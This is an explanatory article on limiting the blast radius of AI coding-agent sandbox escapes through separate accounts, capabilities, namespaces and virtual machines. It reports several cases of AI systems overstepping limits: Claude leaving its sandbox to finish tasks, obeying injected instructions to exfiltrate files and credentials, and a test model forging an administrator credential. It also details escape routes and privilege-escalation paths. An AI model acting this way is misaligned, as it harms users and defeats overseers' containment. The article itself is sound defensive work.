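# Running AI agents with minimal operating-system privileges to limit the damage of a sandbox escape

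## Process permissions, sandboxes and escapes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a browser. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness runs it in a loop, finds the tool calls in its output and executes them. The operating system attaches permissions to every running program, and these limit what the tool calls can access. Developers usually add a sandbox, an enforced boundary around the code the agent runs, but sandboxes sometimes fail. Running the agent with minimal operating-system privileges means that code that escapes the sandbox can read, change or contact very little.

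### A hostile package on a developer's laptop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an unfamiliar project running on a laptop. The agent reads the setup instructions and runs `npm install`, and npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, downloads the project's dependencies. One of them is version 8.14.0 of jscrambler, a real package release. According to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026), it appeared on July 11, 2026 with a preinstall hook, a script that runs during installation, even if nobody ever imports or runs the package. The hook started a program that collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallet information, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools.

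When an agent installs packages itself, the developer loses a chance to hesitate before installing a bad one. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) grades coding tools by autonomy. Up to level L2, a developer must choose to install a package; from L3, the agent may edit the dependency list and install the package itself. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested nine combinations of harness and model on twelve scenarios with hostile setup instructions. Agents followed the instructions without questioning package names, sources or versions, although the same models detected the attacks when asked to look for them. Checking the names in the project's own dependency list would give limited protection, because an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages, according to earlier work cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package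 Detectors?* (2026).

npm itself has become safer. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) introduced npm version 12 four days before the jscrambler release, and version 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the user has explicitly allowed them. Older versions still run them by default. Several popular packages also need their scripts, as GitHub acknowledges in a post on supply chain attacks, so users of the new version will approve some. And hostile code can do without install scripts altogether: The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads that kept its loader in ordinary runtime code. An agent that installs a project's packages usually goes on to run the project, so the delay may be a matter of minutes.

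### Where a process gets its authority

A process is a running program together with what the operating system keeps for it, such as its own memory, open files and network ports. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to time-sharing machines, on which several programs had to use the same resources at once. Ordinary processes have separate memories, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to files mainly by the user account a process runs under. A new process normally inherits its account from the process that started it.

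On the laptop, the developer logs in, opens a terminal and starts the harness. The harness starts a shell for the agent, the shell starts npm, and npm starts the hook. All of these processes run under the developer's account. When the hook tries to open the file that holds the developer's cloud keys, the kernel compares the process's account with the file's owner and permissions, and opens the file because they match. It does not check who wrote the hook. The hook can open SSH keys, the login tokens that command-line tools save in the home directory, and the source code of every other project on the machine in the same way.

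*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why systems of this type are so coarse. Administrators can keep a list of people up to date, but processes appear and vanish constantly, so the system groups them under accounts. The authority a process gets this way is ambient authority, which the paper defines as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who qualifies. A Unix program that asks to open a file presents no credential for that specific file. An open file that one process hands to another is closer to a key, because the first process deliberately gives the second access to that one file.

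The classic remedy is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer (1973) had already credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a short memo about an early time-sharing system. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also wanted fewer interactions among privileged programs, so that anyone who suspected misuse of a privilege would have fewer programs to inspect.

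Saltzer found no example in which the principle of least privilege seriously conflicted with the system's purpose. Most violations, he wrote, seemed to come from "short-term programming convenience". The agent on the laptop fits that description. The developer started it from a terminal that was already open, and nobody decided that a package installer should be able to read cloud keys.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

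A sandbox takes away some of this authority. Three kinds are common, and they differ in what they still share with the host, the machine they run on.

Process rules leave the code sharing the most with the host, because it runs on the host's kernel and often under the developer's own account. The kernel restricts the code by refusing certain requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes such a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can read files but can write only inside the workspace, and they have no network access by default. A hostile script could still read any key files the account can access, so the sandbox would rely on the network rule to stop it from sending them anywhere.

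A container gives the code its own view of the machine. On Linux, namespaces provide separate process numbers, network interfaces, user IDs and mounted file systems, while control groups cap resource use. The code still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel between the two, and this kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles system requests itself. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that its chat product runs on the company's servers.

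A virtual machine has its own kernel. A virtual machine monitor, also called a hypervisor, provides the simulated hardware it runs on. The virtual machine shares with the host only the physical machine, the monitor, and any folders or connections that someone attaches. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the user's selected folder and a settings folder on the host. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

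Sharing less with the host has drawbacks. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers require managing images, that small virtual machines need hardware virtualization support, and that both have startup delays that become noticeable when an agent runs many short commands. It also reports that gVisor slows down build tools and does not run every program. Its own design therefore uses process rules. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which describes a setup for a single developer's laptop, instead uses a virtual machine for full isolation, and containers only for work that needs the graphics processor, because container tools have known flaws. The disagreement seems to be more about how much inconvenience a developer will tolerate than about which boundary is stronger.

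### Four kinds of escape

An escape occurs when code that the agent wrote or controls takes effect outside the sandbox's rules. The landing point is the process, account or machine where that code then runs, and the code's reach is everything it can read, change or contact from there. Escapes can happen without an attacker, and Anthropic reports that it has seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to complete a task.

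In the simplest escape, the harness runs a command outside the sandbox, which requires no software flaw. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command unconfined, and Anthropic's usage data showed users approving roughly 93% of permission prompts. The command can then access everything the developer's account can. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop to the host, because a failed startup of the virtual machine had made the product unusable, but kept code execution inside the virtual machine.

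In another kind of escape, the confined code stays in the sandbox, but a trusted program outside acts on a file or request that the code produced. Security researchers call a program that has been tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a closely related problem in Claude Code. In the most direct case, a downloaded project contained a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The hook ran with the harness's authority, which was the developer's. After the fix, Claude Code doesn't read such files until the user accepts the prompt. An attacker had written the files in these cases, but an agent that is allowed to write to a project folder can leave similar ones for the next program that opens the folder.

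Like a file, a network request can let sandboxed code cause effects outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. A malicious document in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other workspace files to the attacker's account. The code gained no authority on the laptop, but it could send files out because the API accepted the attacker's key. It is arguable whether this counts as an escape, because the traffic obeyed the network rules, which restricted the destination but not the account. Anthropic now runs a proxy that allows only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

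When most people hear "escape", they think of flaws in the kernel or in the container runtime, the software that sets containers up. These flaws matter for process rules and containers because both depend on the host's kernel. The access that escaped code gains depends on the flaw. A flaw in the runtime may leave the code running in a host process under the runtime's account, which can be the administrator or an ordinary user. A flaw that gives control of the kernel is far worse, because the kernel enforces all the other permissions.

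The last kind is a flaw in the virtual machine monitor. Becoming administrator inside the virtual machine disables any protection that the guest kernel was enforcing, but it is not yet an escape. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms around Claude Cowork, two of which are outside the guest kernel and would survive such a takeover. Code that breaks through the monitor usually runs in the host process that runs the virtual machine, and it starts with that process's permissions.

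Anthropic's experience suggests that the two kinds of escape that don't involve a kernel or monitor flaw deserve more attention than they get. Across its products, the standard hypervisors, system-call filters and container runtimes held, and the failures occurred in parts the company had built around them. This is one company's account of its own incidents, and kernel flaws do occur elsewhere. But a stronger sandbox boundary would not have prevented the escapes described above, because they went through a program on the trusted side of it.

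### Likelihood and damage

An attack usually has to get past three other defences before the operating system's permissions matter. One is injection filtering, which uses training, classifiers and input checks to try to stop prompt injections. A prompt injection is text in a file, web page, message or tool result that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Filtering makes a successful attack less likely by influencing how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't limit what the model's tools can do.

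Egress control limits which network destinations a process may contact and which requests it may send. It can keep stolen data on the machine after the other defenses have failed, if the process cannot send the data out through an approved destination.

Pinning ties packages, images and tool definitions to an exact version or cryptographic hash, so they cannot change after approval. A team that had pinned an earlier jscrambler would not have received version 8.14.0 in July.

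Each of these leaves gaps. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a guard that refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted, reasoning that an operating system has to stay secure whatever its users do. Pinning preserves whatever somebody chose, good or bad. In tests of *YUL* (2026), a tool that blocks stale dependencies, agents declared an outdated version from the start in 29% of runs with one model and 39% with another. Anthropic points out that pinning a tool's code also doesn't protect against hostile text in the tool's output.

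In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step telling Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter would have found no sign of an injection. A network rule would have blocked the transfer, and so would running Claude under an account that could not read the credentials file.

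Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which it calls the blast radius. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows whenever an agent gains new capabilities or access. If risk is likelihood times damage, making a filter ten times better while giving the agent access to ten times as much leaves the risk unchanged. Filtering and pinning mostly reduce the likelihood of a failure, while least privilege mostly limits the damage, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

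Minimal privileges cannot eliminate the damage, because an agent can misuse whatever access its job requires. A compromised Claude Cowork could still ruin the folder the user gave it. It is also hard to know in advance what access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle assumes that someone knows what a program needs before it runs, but an agent gets its task from a sentence typed a moment earlier. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to reach that issue and write in one text box. If the next request is to summarize the issue, it no longer needs to write anything. Accounts and kernel rules set before the session starts cannot adjust to each request, so they have to allow everything the session might need.

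## What escaped code can reach

Escaped code can often reach more than the files its process may open, because it can use one permission to get another. *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (Baldwin, 1987) gives an example from Unix. A user lets a group write to their home directory, perhaps to share a project. Without exploiting a bug in any program, anyone in the group can then replace the file of commands that the shell runs when the user logs in. At the next login, the new commands run with the user's privileges.

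Baldwin wrote a tool that worked out which privileges each user of a Unix machine could get, directly or indirectly, and ran it on computers at MIT. It almost always found a hole on its first run. Even a system with security-conscious staff developed serious new holes about twice a month. The same kind of calculation works for escaped code, starting from wherever the code lands instead of from a user.

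### Taking stock of the landing point

The first step is to list what the code has access to when it escapes. Its user account and groups determine which files it can open. A Linux process may also have special privileges, such as the power to change network settings or to ignore file permissions. Environment variables, the named settings that a process passes to the processes it starts, often contain access tokens.

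Open handles need a separate check because they can give a process access that its account doesn't have. A handle is the operating system's reference to a file or connection that a process has already opened. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` the handles, so `cat` could copy the file with no other access to the file system. Hostile code running in a process that inherited an open handle to a key file can likewise read the keys, even if the process's account could not have opened the file.

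Mounted files are files in folders that someone has attached to a container or virtual machine. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Anthropic warns that a link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the program that serves the folder must follow the link before checking the path.

Finally, escaped code can use any reachable sockets, including network addresses and the local connection points through which programs on the same machine communicate. Code that can reach an address can use anything the service there will do for it. After an attacker's document got Claude to upload files through Anthropic's own API, the company concluded that approving a domain is better understood as granting access to every function available there.

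### Adding what the code can gain

From this starting point, escaped code can extend its reach in two ways. It may find a credential, which gives it whatever access the account or service behind it allows. It can use some credentials to create others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI test run in which a model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

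The code may also get another program to act for it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which includes the effects a program can cause through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends copies to Bob, who isn't allowed to read it, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. On a laptop, Alice could be an editor that loads project settings, a scheduled job or a service that runs as administrator. She could also be one of Claude Cowork's local connectors, which link the agent to other software. These run on the host, outside the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other host processes. The agent's authority includes whatever a connector does at its request.

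Each gain can lead to others, so the calculation has to repeat. Let L be everything the code can read, change or contact directly from its landing point. Then:

R₀ = L

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ C(Rₙ) ∪ P(Rₙ)

Rₙ is the code's authority after n rounds, and ∪ combines sets. C(Rₙ) is everything unlocked by the credentials the code can obtain with the authority in Rₙ. P(Rₙ) is everything other programs will do for the code, given the files it can write and the requests it can send. If another program will run commands the code chooses, P(Rₙ) includes everything that program's account can access. The calculation stops at the first round that adds nothing, when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. This final set, called a fixed point, is the reach, R.

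C and P take the whole set of permissions as input because some gains require several permissions at once, and checking permissions one at a time would miss them. Baldwin mentions a route to administrator rights on VMS, another operating system of the time, that required both the right to submit batch jobs and the right to set a job's privileges.

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built a network analyzer on the same principle. Two of its rules cover much of what can happen on a laptop. Code that runs under an account can access that account's files, and code that can write an account's files can eventually run under that account, because the owner may start a program that the code has altered. Ou and colleagues explain that the rounds end because a network has a finite number of accounts, files and services. They assume that gaining a privilege never makes the attacker lose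 an earlier one, so the set grows until nothing is left to add. An attack that crashes a service would break that assumption, but ignoring this only makes the result more cautious.

The result is an upper bound. Nobody can predict whether the developer will open a certain folder or start a certain program, so the calculation assumes that they will. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a conservative bound can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". A defender wants the "no". If the cloud keys are not in R, escaped code cannot get them by any route that C and P cover, although C and P may omit a route.

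The jscrambler hook, for example, ran in the developer's account, so L already contains the home directory, with the cloud keys, the SSH keys and every project. The first round adds the cloud storage and servers that those keys unlock, and whatever the developer's next terminal session can do, because the hook can write to the shell's startup file. A second round might add a database whose password is on one of the servers. If the database gives access to nothing else, the third round adds nothing and the calculation stops. By then, much of R may be outside the laptop.

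### The laptop under three setups

The table below compares three ways of running the agent on this laptop. In the first, the harness and the agent's commands run under the developer's account. In the second, they run under a dedicated account, which has its own copy of the project and no secrets. A supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox, holds the key for the model service and adds it to approved requests. The third setup puts the dedicated account inside a virtual machine that shares one project folder with the host. The virtual machine monitor runs under the developer's account, as is common for desktop software. All three setups also sandbox the agent's commands, and each row assumes that code has escaped the sandbox in one of the four ways described earlier.

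| Escape | Developer's own account | Dedicated account with no secrets | Dedicated account inside a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness runs a command outside the sandbox | **Read:** all the developer's files, including keys and browser data. **Change:** every project and the shell's startup files. **Contact:** the internet, local services and any remote account the keys unlock. | **Read:** the project copy and files open to every account. **Change:** the project copy and the account's own settings. **Contact:** the internet and local services that accept any account. | **Read:** the account's files in the virtual machine and the shared folder. **Change:** the same, where writable. **Contact:** addresses that the virtual machine's network allows. |
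| A trusted program acts on the code's file or request | **Read, change, contact:** as above if the harness or the developer's editor acts. A service that runs as administrator could expose the whole laptop. | **Read, change, contact:** as above if the harness acts. If the developer's editor runs something from the project copy, everything the developer can access. | **Read, change, contact:** as above if the program is inside the virtual machine. If the developer's editor runs something from the shared folder, everything the developer can access. |
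| The code exploits a flaw in the kernel or container runtime | **Read and change:** with a kernel flaw, everything on the laptop. With a runtime flaw, whatever the runtime's account can access. **Contact:** everything the laptop can, using any key found. | **Read, change, contact:** the same as in the developer's own account. A kernel flaw exposes the developer's keys, although the dedicated account has none. | **Read and change:** everything in the virtual machine, and the shared folder as far as the host permits. **Contact:** addresses that the host lets through. |
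| The code exploits a flaw in the virtual machine monitor | There is no monitor. | There is no monitor. | **Read, change, contact:** everything the developer can access, because the monitor runs under that account. If the flaw is in the host's kernel, the whole laptop. |

The dedicated account helps most when the harness runs a command outside the sandbox. The command can still access the project and the internet, but not the developer's keys. A shared folder can remove this protection if the developer opens it in an editor that runs code from project settings, because that code runs under the developer's account. The dedicated account doesn't help after a kernel compromise, because the developer's keys are on the same machine. The virtual machine still helps in that case, but a flaw in its monitor can give escaped code access to the developer's account unless the monitor runs under a more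 restricted one.

Comparing setups also requires a rough idea of how much the things in R are worth and how likely each escape is. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) assigns every service v a weight w(v) and defines the impact of a compromise as the sum of w(v) over all reachable services. It then multiplies the impact at each starting point x by p(x), the probability that an attacker compromises x, and adds up the results. The starting points most likely to be compromised should therefore give access to little of value.

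As an invented example, suppose that one session in 100 on the laptop ends with a command running outside the sandbox, that one in 10,000 ends with a kernel compromise, and that both expose the same keys. Moving the agent to an account that can't read the keys removes 99% of the expected loss, even though it doesn't prevent kernel compromises. If both events were equally likely, it would remove only half. The value of a separate account therefore depends heavily on how often escaped code gets control of the kernel.

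### Can escaped code raise its own privileges?

Code that can break out of a sandbox may also be able to make itself administrator, in which case the account it landed in would hardly matter. Two sets of Linux kernel flaws made this objection harder to dismiss in 2026. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026), Copy Fail became public on April 29 and Dirty Frag on May 7. Each let an ordinary local user become root, the administrator account, on affected versions of Linux. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* explains that researchers found Copy Fail with AI-assisted analysis and that it had been in the kernel since 2017.

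The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries dated between May 18 and July 7, 2026. All nine had patches, but they also had public attack code, and attackers were exploiting two of them. The newest entry, which the tracker does not mark as exploited, is a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes how researchers find a weakness in one area of the kernel's networking code, look for similar assumptions in neighboring areas, and increasingly find them.

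Agents weaken an old reason for leaving kernel flaws unpatched when only someone with local access can exploit them. Ou and colleagues found three such flaws on the workstations of a small network with seven hundred users. The administrators could put off the patches, and the reboots they required, because only trusted users had accounts. An account in which an agent installs unreviewed packages can't be trusted in the same way.

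Many escapes require no skill at exploiting software. When the harness runs a command outside the sandbox, the command runs under the same account, and the kernel still enforces that account's permissions. To become root, the code would need a working exploit for a kernel flaw left unpatched on that machine. The jscrambler hook could collect cloud credentials and browser data without root, because the developer's account could already read them. When a trusted program acts for the code, the permissions of that program's account apply instead.

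It is uncertain how long account limits will contain escaped code. They depend on patching, because code that exploits an unpatched vulnerability can gain more privileges. Public attack code makes that step easier, and Axios describes an OpenAI evaluation, ExploitGym, that tests whether models can find and exploit vulnerabilities on their own.

Ou and colleagues' tool helps people plan for undiscovered flaws by adding an imaginary flaw to the model and repeating the analysis. For a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing each imaginary flaw alone took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. A developer can do a rough version by hand, working out R first with the account limits in place and then assuming the code controls the kernel. Anything that appears only in the second result, and that the developer could not accept losing, should be on another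 machine.

### What still helps after a kernel compromise

Once code controls a kernel, the account limits that the kernel enforced no longer restrict it. Minimal privileges can still help by making the kernel harder to take over in the first place. To exploit a kernel flaw, code has to use the part of the kernel that contains it, so code can't attack interfaces it has no access to. Docker's container software blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls by default, which Docker describes as "moderately protective".

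Copy Fail shows that blocking an interface can prevent an exploit but also break other programs. The flaw was in the kernel's cryptography interface, and exploiting it required a particular type of socket that Docker's default rules allowed. *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* (Docker, 2026) describes two attempts to block these sockets. The first used seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. An older system call could also create the sockets, and seccomp could not filter that call by socket type, so Docker blocked it completely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The next release restored the call and relied on AppArmor and SELinux, whose rules the kernel checks when it creates a socket, regardless of which call is used.

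Docker stresses that only a kernel patch fixes the flaw itself, but for several days many users had no patch to install. A container without access to those sockets would have been safe from this attack even before anyone knew about it.

The same approach fails when the flaw is in something the agent needs. One of the two actively exploited flaws listed in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's tracker is in epoll, a Linux mechanism that lets a program wait for activity on many connections at once. Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, depends on epoll, so a developer could not realistically block it for an agent that works on JavaScript projects.

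The second benefit is that the machine holds nothing valuable, even if the escaped code takes control of the kernel. A dedicated account on the developer's laptop does not provide this benefit, and separate containers on one host may not either. Copy Fail could change the host's shared in-memory copies of files, so an attack from one container could affect others that used the same files. In a virtual machine without secrets, control of the guest kernel adds little to what the agent already had. Claude Cowork's virtual machine holds a token, but Anthropic limits the token to a single session and can revoke it without revoking the user's own credentials.

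### The condition for a last line of defense

A limit can serve as a last line of defense only if the escape has not compromised the component that enforces it. Christodorescu and colleagues use the established term trusted computing base for the components and assumptions that an attacker cannot influence. To account for compromised components, the reach calculation can drop every limit that a component enforces once R includes control of that component, then continue.

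*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent sandbox designed for an attacker who already controls the kernel of the agent's virtual machine. The supervisor runs in a separate virtual machine, outside what the paper calls the workload's "compromise domain", and all file and network requests to the outside have to go through it. The agent receives fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved addresses. Some file rules also run inside the agent's virtual machine. A hostile kernel there could ignore them, but the supervisor would still refuse requests for forbidden files or addresses.

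An attacker who controls the agent's machine can still send any request that the policy allows, and the supervisor will add the real credential. The credential is kept elsewhere, so the attacker cannot copy it and use it without the supervisor. If the attacker takes over the supervisor's own virtual machine, the file and network rules no longer hold, the credentials are no longer protected, and later log entries cannot be trusted. Earlier entries survive, except perhaps those from the last few seconds before the takeover, because the supervisor has already sent them to an outside append-only ledger.

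If the harness runs a command outside the sandbox on the developer's laptop, the kernel can still enforce the user account's limits on it. If the code takes over a guest kernel, only the virtual machine monitor and the host still limit it. If an attacker controls the whole laptop and copies a cloud key, the cloud provider's servers still check what the key may do. A key that can read only one storage folder and cannot create other keys lets the attacker read that folder but nothing else in the cloud account.

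## Separate accounts and reduced process privileges

On Linux, a dedicated account protects the developer mainly through one check, which the kernel makes whenever a process opens a file.

### How Linux decides whether to open a file

Linux identifies every account by a number, the user ID. An account also belongs to a primary group and often to supplementary groups, each with a group ID. A process carries all these IDs. Every file has an owner, a group and nine mode bits. The first three bits control whether the owner may read, write and execute the file, the next three do the same for the group, and the last three for everyone else.

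When a process asks to open a file, the kernel proceeds as follows:

1. It follows the path one folder at a time. The process needs execute permission on each folder, which for a folder means permission to pass through, and one refusal ends the request.
2. It compares the process's user ID with the file's owner. If they match, the owner's three bits decide.
3. If they don't match, it looks for the file's group among the process's groups. If it finds the group there, the group's three bits decide.
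4. Otherwise, the last three bits decide.
5. If the deciding bits refuse, the kernel checks whether the process has a special privilege to ignore them. Processes that run as root normally do.
6. If the request has passed so far, extra rules from a system such as AppArmor or SELinux can still refuse it.

A file can also have an access list that names additional users and groups, which the kernel consults between steps 2 and 4.

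Suppose the agent's account belongs to a group called `project` and may pass through all the folders involved. The developer owns these four files:

| File | Group | Mode bits | Access for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys | developer | `rw-------` | None |
| Source file in a shared project | project | `rw-rw-r--` | Read and write, through the group |
| Settings file with default permissions | developer | `rw-r--r--` | Read, like everyone else |
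| Notes closed to the group | project | `rw----r--` | None |

In the last row, the agent can't read the notes, even though an unrelated account could. The kernel applies only the first set of permission bits that matches the agent, and the agent is in the file's group, whose bits allow nothing.

A dedicated account is the simplest limit because it changes the result of step 2 for every file the developer owns, and nobody has to write a policy or list the secrets. Programs that store secrets often restrict the files to their owner already, and the OpenSSH client refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read. These permissions protect the secrets from the code once it runs under another account.

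The kernel similarly compares accounts when one process tries to act on another. An ordinary process can stop another process, or read its memory and environment variables, only if both run under the same account. Escaped code running under a separate account therefore can't read the access tokens in the developer's open terminal. If the harness also has its own account, the code can't tamper with it either.

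Linux lets any account make outgoing network connections by default, but its firewall can match traffic by the user ID of the sending process. If the agent runs under a separate account, an administrator can block its traffic without blocking the developer's.

### Shared folders, powerful groups and readable files

The developer and the agent usually both need to edit the project. A common arrangement is to create a group for the project, give the group write access to the folder, and set the folder's setgid bit so that new files inherit the group. The shared folder should contain only the project, because making a home directory group-writable creates the security hole that Baldwin found at MIT.

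Linux uses a folder's permissions to decide who may rename or delete the items in it. An agent that can write to the project folder can therefore rename even a read-only subfolder and put a new one in its place. This matters for `.git`, where Git keeps its settings and hooks. Setting the sticky bit on a folder lets only an item's owner or the folder's owner rename or delete that item. But it also prevents the agent from replacing the developer's source files, which Git and many editors do as part of normal work.

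Giving the agent its own copy of the project avoids most of this, and the developer can review the changes before merging them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes another method, an overlay file system, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer that the developer can inspect, apply or discard.

Membership in some supplementary groups amounts to root access. Members of `disk` can read and write the disk device directly, which bypasses the permissions on individual files. Members of `sudo` or `wheel` can usually run commands as root, in some setups without a password. Members of `docker` can control a container engine that normally runs as root. A new account belongs to none of these groups, but a program that starts as root and changes only its user ID keeps its old groups. It has to replace them before changing its user ID, because afterward it no longer has the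 privilege to do so.

Files that every account can read are easier to overlook. On most Linux systems, new files are readable by every account unless the program creating them sets stricter permissions. Web projects often keep database passwords and API keys in a file called `.env`, and `.npmrc` can contain tokens for the package registry. Anthropic lists both among the files to remove or clean before giving an agent even read-only access to a code folder. Closing the developer's home folder to other accounts solves most of the problem at step 1, whatever the permissions of the files inside. Ubuntu did not make this the default for new accounts until version 21.04. By default, any account can also read the command line of every running process, including any password passed as an argument.

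### OpenSSH's unprivileged process

OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines, was an early example of a program designed to give an attacker who took over its most exposed part only an unprivileged account. Its server used to run entirely as root because it had to use the machine's secret key, check passwords and start sessions under any account. It also had to interpret complicated network messages from strangers, and one programming error in that code could give one of them root access.

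In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the OpenSSH server into separate processes. A small monitor kept root privileges. For each connection, it started a child process under an unprivileged account, confined to an empty directory, to handle the network messages. When the child needed a password check or a signature from the secret key, it sent a request to the monitor, which accepted only a few kinds of request and only at the right stage of the login. After a successful login, the child passed the connection's state to the monitor and exited, and the monitor started a new child under the user's own account.

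The change affected about 2% of the existing code, and afterwards roughly two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. The researchers measured no significant slowdown. They also reviewed security flaws in earlier versions and found that the separation would have prevented attackers from using them to gain privileges. Some of these flaws were unknown when the researchers wrote the new design, and they are the most persuasive evidence because nobody could have tailored the design to them. However, the finding is based on where the faulty code would have run, and an attacker who controlled the child process could still have attacked the kernel or looked for an error in the monitor.

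For an agent, the supervisor fills the monitor's role. A coding agent's account will always need more access than the one Provos and colleagues used, because the agent needs compilers, the project and often the network, while an OpenSSH child needs hardly any files before login.

### Dividing up root's powers

Traditional Unix treats root as a single all-powerful account. Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities and can give a process some without the others. One capability allows a process to change network settings, another to ignore file permission bits, and another to switch to any user ID. Some capabilities grant much more power than others. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many unrelated operations that it comes close to full root access, and a process that can switch to any user ID can switch to root's.

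An ordinary process has no capabilities, but it may gain some by running another program, usually a setuid program, which runs with the user ID of the file's owner instead of the person who started it. Examples are `sudo` and `passwd`, which has to edit a password file that ordinary users can't open. If a setuid program contains a flaw, anyone who can start it may be able to become root. A flaw in `sudo` that became public in January 2021 had let any local user become root for almost ten years.

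Linux limits what a process can gain this way with a bounding set, B, which child processes inherit. Let F be the capabilities attached to a program file, counting all of them if the program is setuid and belongs to root. Leaving aside capabilities that the process was already set up to pass on, running the program gives it:

G = F ∩ B

If B is empty, G is empty too. Dropping capabilities from the bounding set therefore removes them permanently from the process and every program it starts later.

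A process running as root without capabilities still has user ID 0. Root owns most of the system's configuration files, so the process passes the owner check in step 2 and needs no special privilege to change them. The agent's code should also run under an ordinary user ID, with no way to switch back to 0.

The `no_new_privs` flag prevents a process from gaining privileges by running another program. Once the flag is set, neither the process nor its descendants can clear it. Linux then ignores setuid bits and file capabilities when any of these processes runs a program, so the program runs under the same account as before. `sudo` stops working, and an attacker would have gained nothing from the 2021 flaw. An unprivileged process must also have the flag set before it can install a seccomp filter or Landlock rules, because a setuid program could behave dangerously if someone else had chosen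 which of its requests fail.

The flag doesn't remove privileges a process already has, so a process that starts as root stays root. It also applies only when a process runs a program, so escaped code can still request actions from a service that already runs as root.

Anthropic's example of a hardened container drops all capabilities, sets `no_new_privs`, and runs the agent with user ID 1000. On many Linux laptops, 1000 is also the developer's user ID, because it is the first number that Ubuntu and Debian assign to a person. The kernel compares user IDs and ignores usernames, so without further measures, code that escapes from this container with its user ID unchanged would run as the developer.

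### What root in a container means outside it

A user namespace prevents this collision by giving a group of processes their own numbering. The kernel keeps a table for each namespace that translates its IDs into the host's. An entry in the table consists of three numbers, the first ID inside, the first ID outside and the length of the range. With the entry `0 100000 65536`, an ID i inside the namespace corresponds to this ID on the host:

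h(i) = 100000 + i, for 0 ≤ i < 65536

Root inside the namespace is therefore account 100000 outside it. Root can have every capability within the namespace, but these capabilities work only on what the namespace controls, such as its private network interfaces. If root tries to open a file on the host, the kernel checks permissions using the ID 100000, which owns nothing there.

Docker offers this translation as an option called `userns-remap`, which Anthropic recommends as additional hardening to limit the damage of an escape. But the container engine still runs as root, so a flaw in the engine remains dangerous.

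Rootless containers remove that danger by running the engine under an ordinary account too, so escaped code doesn't become root on the host. Root inside the container usually corresponds to whichever account started the engine. If the developer started it, code that escapes as container root runs as the developer and can read the cloud keys. The dedicated agent account should start the engine instead, to protect the developer's files as well.

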